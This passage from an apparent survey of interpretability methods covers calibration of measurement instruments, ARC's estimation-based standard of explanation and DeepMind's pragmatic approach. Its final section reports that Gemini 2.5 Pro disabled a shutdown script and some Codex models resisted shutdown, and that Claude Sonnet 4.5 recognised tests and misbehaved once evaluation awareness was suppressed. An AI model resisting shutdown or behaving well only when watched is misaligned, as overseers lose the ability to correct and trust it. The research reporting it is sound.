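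Some of the variation between collections may be genuine, since a feature for programming code has little to respond to in Wikipedia. That can't explain why scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text. Averages were steadier, with the mean detection score on Pythia-160M staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four collections. The comparison by Heap and colleagues relied on averages, so this problem affects it less than it would a claim about one feature. The study used a single scoring model, one layer per language model and three autoencoder architectures, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. It also tested only reliability, and a perfectly repeatable score could still be high for bad descriptions.

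Researchers can check reliability with little effort by repeating the scoring on several random draws, as van der Ben and colleagues recommend. Rerunning the same inputs is a much weaker check. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) repeated its interventions in reverse order and with a different batch size, and required at least 90% of the effects in a group to exceed ten times the change this produced. This rules out numerical noise, but it does not test whether other prompts would give the same result.

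### A positive control that failed

Orion Reblitz-Richardson's *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* documents six measurement failures that at first looked like findings. They come from a research programme on how language models refuse requests and represent moral content. The programme used OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

One of them depends on how many directions the activations vary in. If we record a model's activations at one position over many texts, we can find perpendicular directions that together account for all the variation, and the variance along each is an eigenvalue λ of the covariance matrix. The participation ratio summarises them:

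PR = (sum of the λ)² / (sum of the λ²)

The participation ratio is an effective number of dimensions. With four directions of variance 1, it is 4²/4 = 4. If one variance is 9 and the others stay at 1, it falls to 12²/84, or about 1.7, because most of the variation now lies along a single direction.

Reblitz-Richardson measured it at the last control token before the model's reply, where the programme studied refusal. It was 14.7 for OLMo-3, 8.6 for Qwen, 10.2 for Llama and 12.8 for GPT-OSS (after standardisation), although these models' residual streams have thousands of dimensions. It was several times higher at the words of the request in the three models where it was measured there.

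The instrument that failed there measures how far a direction lies inside a subspace. A direction of length 1 scores 1 if it lies entirely inside the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. Reblitz-Richardson had built a three-dimensional subspace from differences between average activations on texts with different moral content, and wanted to know whether other directions, such as the one for refusal, lay in it. As a positive control, moral directions that were not used to build the subspace should have scored high. On OLMo-3 they scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.557, which came from random directions with the same covariance as the activations.

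The low dimension explains this. In a space of D equal dimensions, a random direction has a typical projection of about √(k/D) onto a k-dimensional subspace. With k = 3 and D = 14.7, this gives 0.45, in the middle of the range for the positive control, so directions chosen for their moral content scored about as high as random ones at this position. In a space of 4,096 equal dimensions, the typical projection would be 0.03, and a score of 0.45 would be strong evidence. If the refusal direction had scored 0.4, a researcher might have reported that refusal is separate from morality, even though the instrument could not have detected a connection.

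Reblitz-Richardson now treats a low participation ratio as a warning. To judge what counts as low, Reblitz-Richardson compares the ratio with its value after shuffling each dimension independently across texts, which keeps every dimension's variance but destroys the correlations between dimensions. In all four models, the ratio was 4 to 8% of its shuffled value. But the warning was a false alarm for GPT-OSS, where the positive control scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48, so running the control at the position in question is the better test.

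### A null that was too high

A null can also fail. On Qwen, one dimension of the residual stream held 59% of the variance, and on Llama another held 32%, while the largest on OLMo-3 held 1.4%. Other researchers had already described such outlier dimensions, also called massive activations. Random directions with the same covariance as the activations mostly point along the outliers. For example, if one direction has variance 100 and ten others have variance 1, a typical random draw has about 0.9 of its length along the large one. Any subspace containing that direction then gives almost every draw a score near 0.9.

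The 95th percentile of the null was 0.92 on Qwen, close to the maximum of 1, compared with 0.36 on Llama and 0.26 on OLMo-3. Almost no score can exceed 0.92, so the test would reject real structure along with spurious structure. In the statistical view, nulls are used to prevent false findings, but a saturated null produces false negatives, and a researcher who checks only whether the result is significant will not distinguish these from a real absence of structure.

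The usual remedy is to standardise the activations by dividing each dimension by its standard deviation. This raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 on Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 on Llama. But standardising can also remove differences in variance that matter, and in one case it gave the opposite result to removing the outlier dimensions. The refusal direction scored higher than the control directions with standardised activations (0.20 against 0.10), but lower with the outlier dimensions removed (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). Reblitz-Richardson concludes that such a disagreement calls for measuring at another position or with another prompt format, because adjusting the null cannot settle it.

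### A sum that came to three

Some positive controls come from arithmetic. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the separate contributions to a direction must add up to its total. For the refusal direction on OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson divided the sum of the contributions by the total and got 3.05 instead of 1. The original check required only a ratio of at least 0.90, so 3.05 passed.

The error arose because the calculation skipped a step in OLMo-3's architecture. Llama and Qwen add a layer's output to the residual stream unchanged, but OLMo-3 rescales it first. Multiplying each contribution by its layer's scaling factor brought the ratio to 0.9999. Because the factor varies from layer to layer, the correction shrank some contributions more than others. The share credited to the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, rose from 0.23 to 0.38. The check now requires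 a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10.

### Four recommended moves

Reblitz-Richardson draws four recommendations from these failures. One is to place every measurement on a scale between a null and a positive control, to show whether a value of 0.4 is high or low for this instrument at this position.

Another way to tell whether a puzzling result comes from a faulty intervention is to check a different outcome that the same intervention should change. On Llama, swapping the activations for a request's content with those of another request changed refusal in inconsistent directions, but it changed the model's moral judgement consistently. This showed that the intervention worked. Refusal could not increase much because the model already refused 83 to 100% of these requests.

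A third recommendation is to calculate, before an expensive run, the smallest effect the experiment could detect. For the Llama refusal measurements, the key ratio had an interval from −2.3 to 4.9. The calculation avoided a pointless run by showing that more samples would not narrow the interval to a useful width, because the outcome in the denominator stayed near its maximum.

The last is to state the layer of an intervention relative to the layer where the model's decision is fixed. Reblitz-Richardson compared the effect of adding harmful content with that of removing it, using a score that is positive when adding has more effect. At layer 16 the score was +0.82 for Llama and −0.20 for OLMo-3, but at layer 12 the scores were −0.28 and −0.54. Most of the apparent difference in how the two models refuse therefore came from measuring Llama too late, at a layer where removing harmful content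 no longer had the consistent effect it had at earlier layers.

All this evidence comes from one research programme and four models, and Reblitz-Richardson demonstrated each failure on only one or two of those models. The paper also gives no basis for estimating how many failures the four moves would miss, because it includes only failures that someone noticed. A reviewer with no memory of the project found one error in the programme's earlier published work by rereading the results, not through the written protocol.

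### Structure planted on purpose

A researcher can measure an instrument's error rates by building data with known structure. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for a method from linguistics. They wanted to know whether a language model's representation of "walk" as a verb is only the sum of a part for "walk" and a part for verbs, or also contains something specific to the combination. Their method averages the activations for each word in each class, then splits every average into an overall mean, a word effect, a class effect and a remainder, called the interaction.

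Suppose the averages for one dimension are as follows:

| Word | As a noun | As a verb |
|---|---|---|
| walk | 1 | 5 |
| run | 3 | 11 |

The overall mean is 5. The word effects are −2 for "walk" and +2 for "run", and the class effects are −3 for nouns and +3 for verbs. These predict 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 5, so the interaction is −1.

With real data, the remainder also includes noise, because each average covers a limited number of sentences. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the sentences into two halves, computed the interaction in each and multiplied the two results. Independent errors cancel on average, while a real interaction appears in both halves.

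To calibrate the method, they set the components directly in artificial representations, with no model or training, and ran it 252,000 times under different conditions. In wide representations with 24 observations per word and class, the method measured a planted interaction of 10% as 10.07%, and it flagged an interaction in essentially every run that contained one. Where they had planted nothing, it flagged an interaction in about 5% of runs, as expected for a 95% interval. Across all widths and effects, the false alarm rate was at most 10%, except for the class effect in the narrowest representations, where it reached 14%. The interaction's false alarm rate was still about 6% when they made the variation between sentences 50 times larger than the variation between words and classes.

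A second measurement in the same paper, which tests whether word and class effects share directions, did worse in narrow representations. It detected a planted overlap in 89% of runs at a width of 2,048 but in only 9% at a width of 8. A calibration therefore applies only to conditions like those of the test. Houghton and colleagues studied language models with widths of 768 and above, where both measurements worked reasonably well.

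### From planted to trained structure

Structure planted in a model may be easier to find than structure learned in training. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal tests to six circuits and found that those hard-coded into a model had the ideal properties, while those discovered in trained transformers had them to varying degrees. An instrument that recovers an isolated circuit might still miss a mechanism that is spread over many components or mixed with others.

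Planting structure in the training data doesn't solve this problem, because the network may learn a different structure. Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages. When a language contained no interaction, their method still detected one in 45% of the ReLU networks. If they had treated the language as the ground truth, these detections would have counted as false alarms. But the calibration on artificial representations suggests that the networks created the interaction themselves.

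A relu unit can easily turn additive inputs into an interaction. Suppose a unit receives +1 or −1 from the word and +1 or −1 from the class, and outputs the relu of their sum. The output is 2 when both are positive and 0 in the other three cases, and no sum of a word effect and a class effect can produce that pattern. A linear network cannot create an interaction from additive inputs, because a linear function of them is itself additive. The interactions were small (a median of about 0.6% in the widest networks) but probably real.

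Another answer to the objection is to use trained networks with a known mechanism. *MechRL* (2026) tests an automatic method for finding circuits partly by whether it recovers the components in published circuits. This is closer to the intended use, but researchers found the published circuits with instruments such as ablation. *Mechanistic Validity* points out that agreement is partly automatic if the same family of instruments produced both the reference and the new result. Reblitz-Richardson's moral directions have a similar weakness as a control, since they came from another measurement on the same model. The arithmetic check avoids this weakness because contributions to the residual stream must add up to the total in any network, trained or not.

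The objection weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. If an instrument can't detect clean structure that a researcher planted, there is little reason to trust it when it detects none in a trained network. A pass shows that the instrument can work under the tested conditions. The researcher can bring those conditions closer to the real case, for instance by adding a known direction to a trained model's activations at decreasing strengths until the instrument no longer detects it. This gives a detection limit amid the model's own noise and outlier dimensions, though only for structure of the form the researcher added.

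## The explanatory view: understanding must yield a proof or a prediction without sampling

An instrument can beat every null model and pass every positive control while the researcher still can't say why the network gets its answers right. Under the stricter explanatory view, someone who understands a network should be able to work out facts about its behaviour, such as its accuracy, from its weights, without assuming that a sample of inputs is representative. Two lines of research have made this standard measurable. One requires a proof, and the other, led by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, requires an estimate at least as accurate as sampling would give for the same amount of computation.

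### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues developed the proof version in 2024, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a short list (the Max-of-K task) and wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies. Each strategy yields a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all possible lists.

Such proofs range from long ones with tight bounds to short ones with loose bounds. The brute-force proof runs the model on every list and counts the correct answers. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, this takes 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, runs. The bound equals the true accuracy, but the proof contains no insight into the model. At the other extreme, anyone can prove in one line that the accuracy is at least 0%. A proof in between has to cover many lists with one argument,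 and writing it requires knowing something about how the model works.

These models find the largest number by paying attention to it. How much attention it gets depends mainly on the largest number itself, the next largest and the last one in the list. A proof can therefore group the lists that share these three numbers, which gives at most 64<sup>3</sup>, or about 262,000, groups, and compute the worst case for each group. If the model would be right even then, every list in the group counts as correct. Cheaper proofs analyse the paths from input to output separately and replace some weight matrices with simpler approximations. The averages over the 151 models were:

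| Proof | Operations to check it | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2<sup>40</sup> | 99.9% |
| Groups of lists | 2<sup>25</sup> | 98.5% |
| Separate paths | 2<sup>21</sup> | 83.2% |
| Separate paths, two of them approximated | 2<sup>21</sup> | 30.3% |

Grouping the lists cuts the computation by a factor of about 33,000 and weakens the bound by only 1.5 percentage points. Approximating the paths makes the bound useless and saves little computation on models this small, though the computation for those paths would grow more slowly as the number of allowed values increased.

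Weights that seem to do nothing loosen the bound. In one model, the matrix that determines attention acts almost entirely along one direction, which roughly ranks the numbers by size. The strength of this direction (its singular value) is about 7,440, and that of the next is about 15. But this matrix is a product of four others, and multiplying them out takes too much computation for a compact proof. The proof has to bound the leftovers in each of the four separately and allow for them reinforcing one another. Suppose 1,024 errors of +1 or −1 are added. If they are unrelated, the total is typically about 32 in size, but a proof that uses no further information about them has to allow for 1,024. This gap multiplies over several matrices. Using less computation to bound the attention calculation alone loosens the bound by 30 to 40 percentage points.

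Gross and colleagues concluded that this structureless noise is a serious obstacle to larger proofs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* goes further and calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, because a proof must account for every way parts of the network could interact. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a counterpart to the grouped proof that approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proved bounds were, but they carry no guarantee. More recent work tends to prove weaker claims. For instance, the circuits in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* provably agree with the full model within a chosen region of inputs.

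### Assuming no structure by default

ARC instead assumes that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a relation. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but 1/10 is the obvious estimate because nobody knows of a reason for any other figure. ARC calls such an estimate, together with the structure that supports it, a heuristic explanation.

The logic circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) shows how such an estimate changes. If each input is true half the time, each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so the default estimate for the whole circuit is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But x₂ appears in both brackets, so the circuit is true exactly when all three inputs are. Noticing this raises the estimate to 1/8. A proof never needs such a revision, but every other relation must be ruled out before it can start.

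Interpretability researchers already reason this way. If an early neuron in an image model detects curves and feeds a later curve detector, they assume that no unnoticed neuron cancels its effect. The Alignment Research Center considers this assumption reasonable unless someone finds such a neuron. The quality of the estimate therefore depends on how thoroughly researchers have searched for structure, so they need a way to tell when the search is complete.

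### Surprise accounting

ARC's answer is to count what remains unexplained, in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin that lands heads carries one bit and an event with probability 1/100 carries about 6.6. The rule is:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term counts the things in the explanation that had to turn out a certain way for no stated reason. This prevents a researcher from getting a perfect fit by adding a long list of special cases.

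In ARC's example, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates has eight inputs. Two tree-shaped halves each receive all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE on all 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 possible inputs.

| Structure pointed out so far | Explanation | Behaviour | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
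| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could be TRUE or FALSE, so each takes one bit. An OR gate gives TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the OR gate reduces each output to log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. The complete pattern shows that one half is the negation of the other, so the circuit computes "X or not X", which is always true.

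The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe, and including it lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. A search that kept only large improvements would have discarded the pattern and missed the full explanation.

ARC judges whether more structure remains by comparing the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. This circuit was built by copying and negating a random half, so 23 bits is about all there is to find. For a trained network, the number of bits in the weights is an upper limit on the selection. The same accounting applies to memorised facts, so a lookup table explains them well enough unless another explanation has a lower total.

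### The no-coincidence conjecture

Surprise accounting is useful only if surprising behaviour has reasons that someone could state. ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture makes this precise for one property of one kind of circuit. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) state the conjecture in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* as follows.

A random reversible circuit C maps 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings and never sends two inputs to the same output. P(C) is the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2<sup>2n</sup> inputs of this form, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>, so we should expect about 2<sup>n</sup> exceptions to P(C). For n = 10, that is about a thousand exceptions among a million inputs. The probability of having none is roughly e<sup>−1024</sup>,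 or less than one in 10<sup>440</sup>.

The conjecture is that a polynomial-time algorithm V(C, π) exists, which reads a circuit and a proposed explanation π, and for which:

- whenever P(C) is true, V accepts at least one π;
- for 99% of random circuits, V accepts no π at all.

The second condition is deliberately lenient. V may accept explanations for up to 1% of random circuits, although P(C) holds for a vastly smaller share. So π only has to show that C has some feature that at least 99% of random circuits lack, which is easier than proving P(C). Since P(C) essentially never holds by chance, the conjecture amounts to the claim that whenever P(C) holds, the circuit contains a structural reason for it that is short enough to write down and quick to check. Requiring a short proof of P(C) in every case would be a far stronger condition, and probably too strong, because P(C) is a statement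 about exponentially many inputs.

Dunbar and Aaronson argue that if the conjecture is true, it is evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, they argue, inscrutable circuits may be common and we should expect them inside AI models. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that π exists, and finding π could still take too long.

They also propose a version for neural networks, where the rare property is that no input from a given set produces an all-negative output. Knowing how rare this is requires random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, and ordinary relu networks don't qualify. In a very wide random relu network, two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one relu layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, approaching 1 with depth. Dunbar and Aaronson show that the correlation decays to zero exactly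 when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. Subtracting 0.40 from relu is enough. Their result uses a wide-network approximation that, for most activation functions, requires the width to grow exponentially with the depth.

### Matching sampling

An explanation that can't be used would not help anyone predict a network's behaviour, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) currently uses a practical standard. An explanation should let an algorithm estimate a network's average output at least as well as sampling does. ARC calls the conjecture that this is always possible the matching sampling principle.

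For each architecture, the principle posits an estimator that receives the network's weights, an explanation no longer than the weights (up to a constant factor), and a tolerance ε. It has three requirements:

1. The estimator takes no longer than 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
3. It is mechanistic.

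If ε = 0.1, for example, the estimator gets as much time as about 100 runs of the network and must be as accurate as the average of 100 samples. Under the requirements so far, the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC prevents this by giving the network a second input, the context, and requiring a good estimate on average over random contexts, because a short explanation can't list the answers for all of them.

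"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC gives an example of what the term rules out. Suppose the default estimate of the average output of a network with n-bit inputs is 0, and the estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator must return 100/2<sup>n</sup>, because the runs establish only those 100 outputs and give no structural reason to expect similar outputs on the other inputs. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator may return 1 only when given that explanation.

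*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) extends the rule to the network's parts. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator is not allowed to treat them as correlated in general. Most probes, ablation scores and sparse autoencoders would fail this requirement, since researchers fit or average them over sampled inputs. The rule is strict because ARC worries about models that behave well on every input anyone tests and badly on others. But without a definition, only particular cases of the general principle can be proved or refuted.

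Knowing a model's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a catastrophic output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the results to get 10<sup>−18</sup>. Without that knowledge, they would need about 10<sup>18</sup> samples to see the event once.

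### A first case: wide random networks

The simplest mechanistic estimate is the average output of a single ReLU unit with a standard Gaussian input, which is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average from 10,000 samples gives a typical error of 0.006. Deep networks are harder because later units receive sums of many earlier outputs, which are close to Gaussian but not exactly so.

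Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, handle this with cumulants. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network.) First-order cumulants are the averages of the activations, and second-order cumulants are their covariances. All higher cumulants are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the activations depart from one. The algorithm starts from the known cumulants of the input and updates them layer by layer. It calculates the effect of each weight matrix exactly. It approximates the activation function with a polynomial and drops the smallest terms. The average at the last layer is the estimate, which the algorithm obtains without running the network on any input.

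If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n<sup>K</sup>. To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε², and the best version of the algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε². At width 256, the algorithm would be 256 times faster, ignoring constant factors, which are not specified in the theorem. The proof assumes a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and a small enough ε.

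The experiments used ReLU networks and checked the estimates against about 17 billion samples each. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. The algorithms often do worse than sampling when compared by running time, which Hilton attributes to code that nobody has seriously optimised for the hardware.

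The most striking result was for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that the average became the probability that a unit exceeds a threshold. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below 1/5,695, but the algorithm still had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower.

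ARC has similar estimators for other random objects, including random logic formulas and the permanents of random matrices.

### What an estimate shows about structure

A researcher can correctly predict a network's average output without identifying its mechanism. Networks A and B from the first section both return |x|, which averages 0.80 over standard Gaussian inputs. The calculation from A's weights is 0.40 + 0.40 and the one from B's is 2 × 0.40 − 0, so a researcher who mistook one network for the other would still get the right average.

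The mistake appears when the weights change. Without their relu(x) units, A averages 0.40 and B averages 0. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, includes a similar test. The researcher adds enough noise to a network's weights to change its accuracy, makes an estimate for each noisy copy and averages the squared errors. An explanation that matched the original network by luck should do badly.

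An explanation that passes may still be unreadable. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) discusses a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. ARC's methods would never produce the statement that the program "is not trying". Their estimate of its chance of winning would be lower in those games, because the explanation has to include whatever makes trying effective. Under this view, an explanation can therefore certify a quantity without stating a structural claim in words.

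### Networks that nobody can explain yet

AlgZoo contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of networks that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest network that ARC describes has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. A hand-built version has two units, which hold relu(x₁ − x₀) and relu(x₀ − x₁). Given 3 and then 5, they hold 2 and 0, which shows that the first number is smaller. The trained network does nearly the same, but in some regions the weights it puts on the two numbers differ by about one part in 2<sup>11</sup>. From this difference, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating that rate by sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

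The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in four regions, and 11 for each of the two near-equalities. ARC judges that this total plausibly matches the selection that training applied, and so counts the network as fully understood. The method doesn't scale because it requires checking the regions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with depth.

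ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the checking for the 32-parameter network that reads three numbers, and believes it more or less understands that network. It has failed to understand the next one it studied closely, which has 16 units and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC worked out what five of the units do. One holds the largest number before the newest, and another holds how much the newest number raises that maximum. The other three hold similar maxima, two of which leave out an earlier position. The researchers used this idea to hand-build a 22-unit network that is 99% accurate.

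Five identified units and a working reconstruction would be a good result in much circuits research. ARC considers this result incomplete because the other 11 units are densely connected and nobody can derive the 95.3% from what is known. For this model, ARC would consider an estimate that matched sampling to be a major breakthrough.

Christiano confirmed in 2026 that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be "a huge milestone". In a comment on the same post, a developer reports an exact account of the 432-parameter network, using private code. The reported accuracy matches a sampled figure to six decimal places. An independent calculation would normally differ by more, so the account may be based on the same samples.

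### Random networks as the base case

The statistical view compares an instrument's scores with those it gives random networks. On the explanatory view, the researcher calculates what a particular set of weights would do if it had no structure beyond what someone has already identified. The difference between this estimate and the network's actual behaviour measures the structure still missing from the explanation.

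Suppose the default estimate for the average output of a network that outputs 0 or 1 is 0.50, and 10,000 samples give 0.49. The sampling error is 0.005, so the difference is unlikely to be sampling noise, and more samples could confirm whether it is. ARC would then look for a reason for the difference. Two parts of the network might share an input, as in the circuit with x₂, or only the first 10 of 100 input bits might affect the output. Those 10 bits have 1,024 combinations, and outputting 1 on 49% of them would be an ordinary result for 1,024 coin flips. The explanation would then only need to identify which bits matter, and the estimator could check the combinations directly.

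This avoids the random-weight test's problem with structure that random networks share, because a mechanistic estimate can account for that structure in both random and trained networks. The approach also shows why we have to calculate the base case. Someone who assumed that a random ReLU network gives unrelated outputs on unrelated inputs would mistake the correlations Dunbar and Aaronson describe for learned structure.

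Unlike the random-weight test, this approach gives no error rate. A gap between the estimate and the network's behaviour may reflect learned structure or a poor approximation. At present, the base case is accurate enough to distinguish the two only for wide and fairly shallow random networks.

### From random networks to trained ones

These results may not carry over to large trained models, which are neither random nor tiny. The method works on random networks because their activations are nearly Gaussian, so low-order cumulants capture most of what matters. Training can make specific high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that drops them will then give wrong estimates without warning. Wu and colleagues found possible evidence of this when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training,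 possibly because the network became less random as it learned. Their method also requires a known formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the text that people send to a chatbot.

ARC replies that every trained network began as a random one. Hilton compares the plan to a proof by induction, with the random network as the base case. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training updates the weights. Under Winer's agenda, published in June 2026, researchers would monitor training to detect structure as it enters the network and convert it into advice for the estimator, such as which high-order cumulants to track. They would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure and train the model to reduce that estimate.

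An explainer that follows the training doesn't have to search a finished network for structure from scratch. One version of the matching sampling principle covers this case and allows finding the explanation to take about as long as training did. The advice could be a compressed description of the weights, which would make them look like a random draw from a more structured distribution. Hilton concedes that this doesn't quite work as ARC first stated it. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

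Even the base case, random networks, is unfinished. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd offered prizes for better estimates on these networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicted that the best algorithms would avoid sampling entirely. The first phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers, and improved forms of sampling did best, according to *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's summary of the published entries. Simple propagation of means and covariances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one team's report, calls analytic estimates "the wrong branch" after the team had put most of its effort into them.

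These results are stronger evidence against the current methods than against the principle. The leading entries were far more accurate than any published entry, and their teams did not describe their methods. Several published entries used analytic estimates to make their sampling more efficient. The networks were also unusually deep for their width. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which was 1/8 here and 1/64 in the four-layer networks where their method did well. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced networks of width 1,024 with 16 layers, a ratio of 1/64.

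Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, separates two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which here means training the network. Christiano gives the second bet less than even odds, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

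## The pragmatic view: a measurement is judged by what it helps people do

On the pragmatic view, partial knowledge of a network is enough if it helps someone complete a task that matters. ARC, by contrast, counts a network as unexplained even after identifying five of its units and building a working replacement. The fullest statement of the pragmatic view is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), in which Neel Nanda and the rest of the company's interpretability team explain why they changed their approach.

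### Why the team gave up on full reverse engineering

The team originally aimed for complete reverse engineering, a full account of how a network computes, but was disappointed by its own progress and that of others. Sparse autoencoders leave part of each activation unexplained, and training larger ones keeps revealing new concepts in that remainder. Ablations are hard to interpret because other components may compensate for the ablated one. The behaviours that now matter most involve large models, long chains of reasoning and tool use, where most existing techniques work poorly.

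Google DeepMind's team suspects that networks have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy heuristics. The team credits past successes to that structure and is willing to leave the heuristics unexplained.

Each project starts from a goal for future AI systems, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. Nobody can study future systems yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task, which is a measurable task on current models. A proxy task is good if success would persuade them that they were closer to the goal. Proxy tasks can also test understanding, as when some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to find it.

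A proxy task can be a single prediction about an intervention, as long as the outcome doesn't depend on interpretability concepts. The team considers "this feature seems to represent evaluation awareness" weaker evidence than "adding this vector makes the model blackmail more often". A reader can check the second claim by counting blackmail attempts, but accepting the first requires trusting a description of the feature.

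The team also recommends method minimalism, which means trying the simplest methods first and designing new ones only when those fail. For example, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished some maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions had priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to look inside the network. The same fix may not work with other models, since the research organisation Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown.

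The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. The researchers built a vector for evaluation awareness from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not provide a better one. When the researchers subtracted this vector from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

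The evaluators learned something important about the model from this, although nobody had worked out how it recognises tests. For the result to hold, the vector must affect the output, but it need not be the only mechanism. The result also rests on the structural assumption that the vector contains nothing that encourages misbehaviour. If it contained such a thing, the steering itself could have produced the 8%. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but thinks it unlikely here. A pragmatic researcher therefore still has to defend some structural claims, though fewer.

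### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. It now considers measuring progress this way a mistake, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. Korznikov and colleagues give a reason to distrust the measure. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading architectures explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features.

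In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, turned instead to the practical task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. Some of the requests included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training set. They expected probes that used only a few autoencoder features to generalise well, because such probes should be less able to pick up accidental patterns.

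Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so chance is 0.5. An ordinary linear probe on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

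Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.039 to 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, because the autoencoders had discarded information that the probe needed. A drop of 0.048 means that the probe ranks about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 for the original probe.

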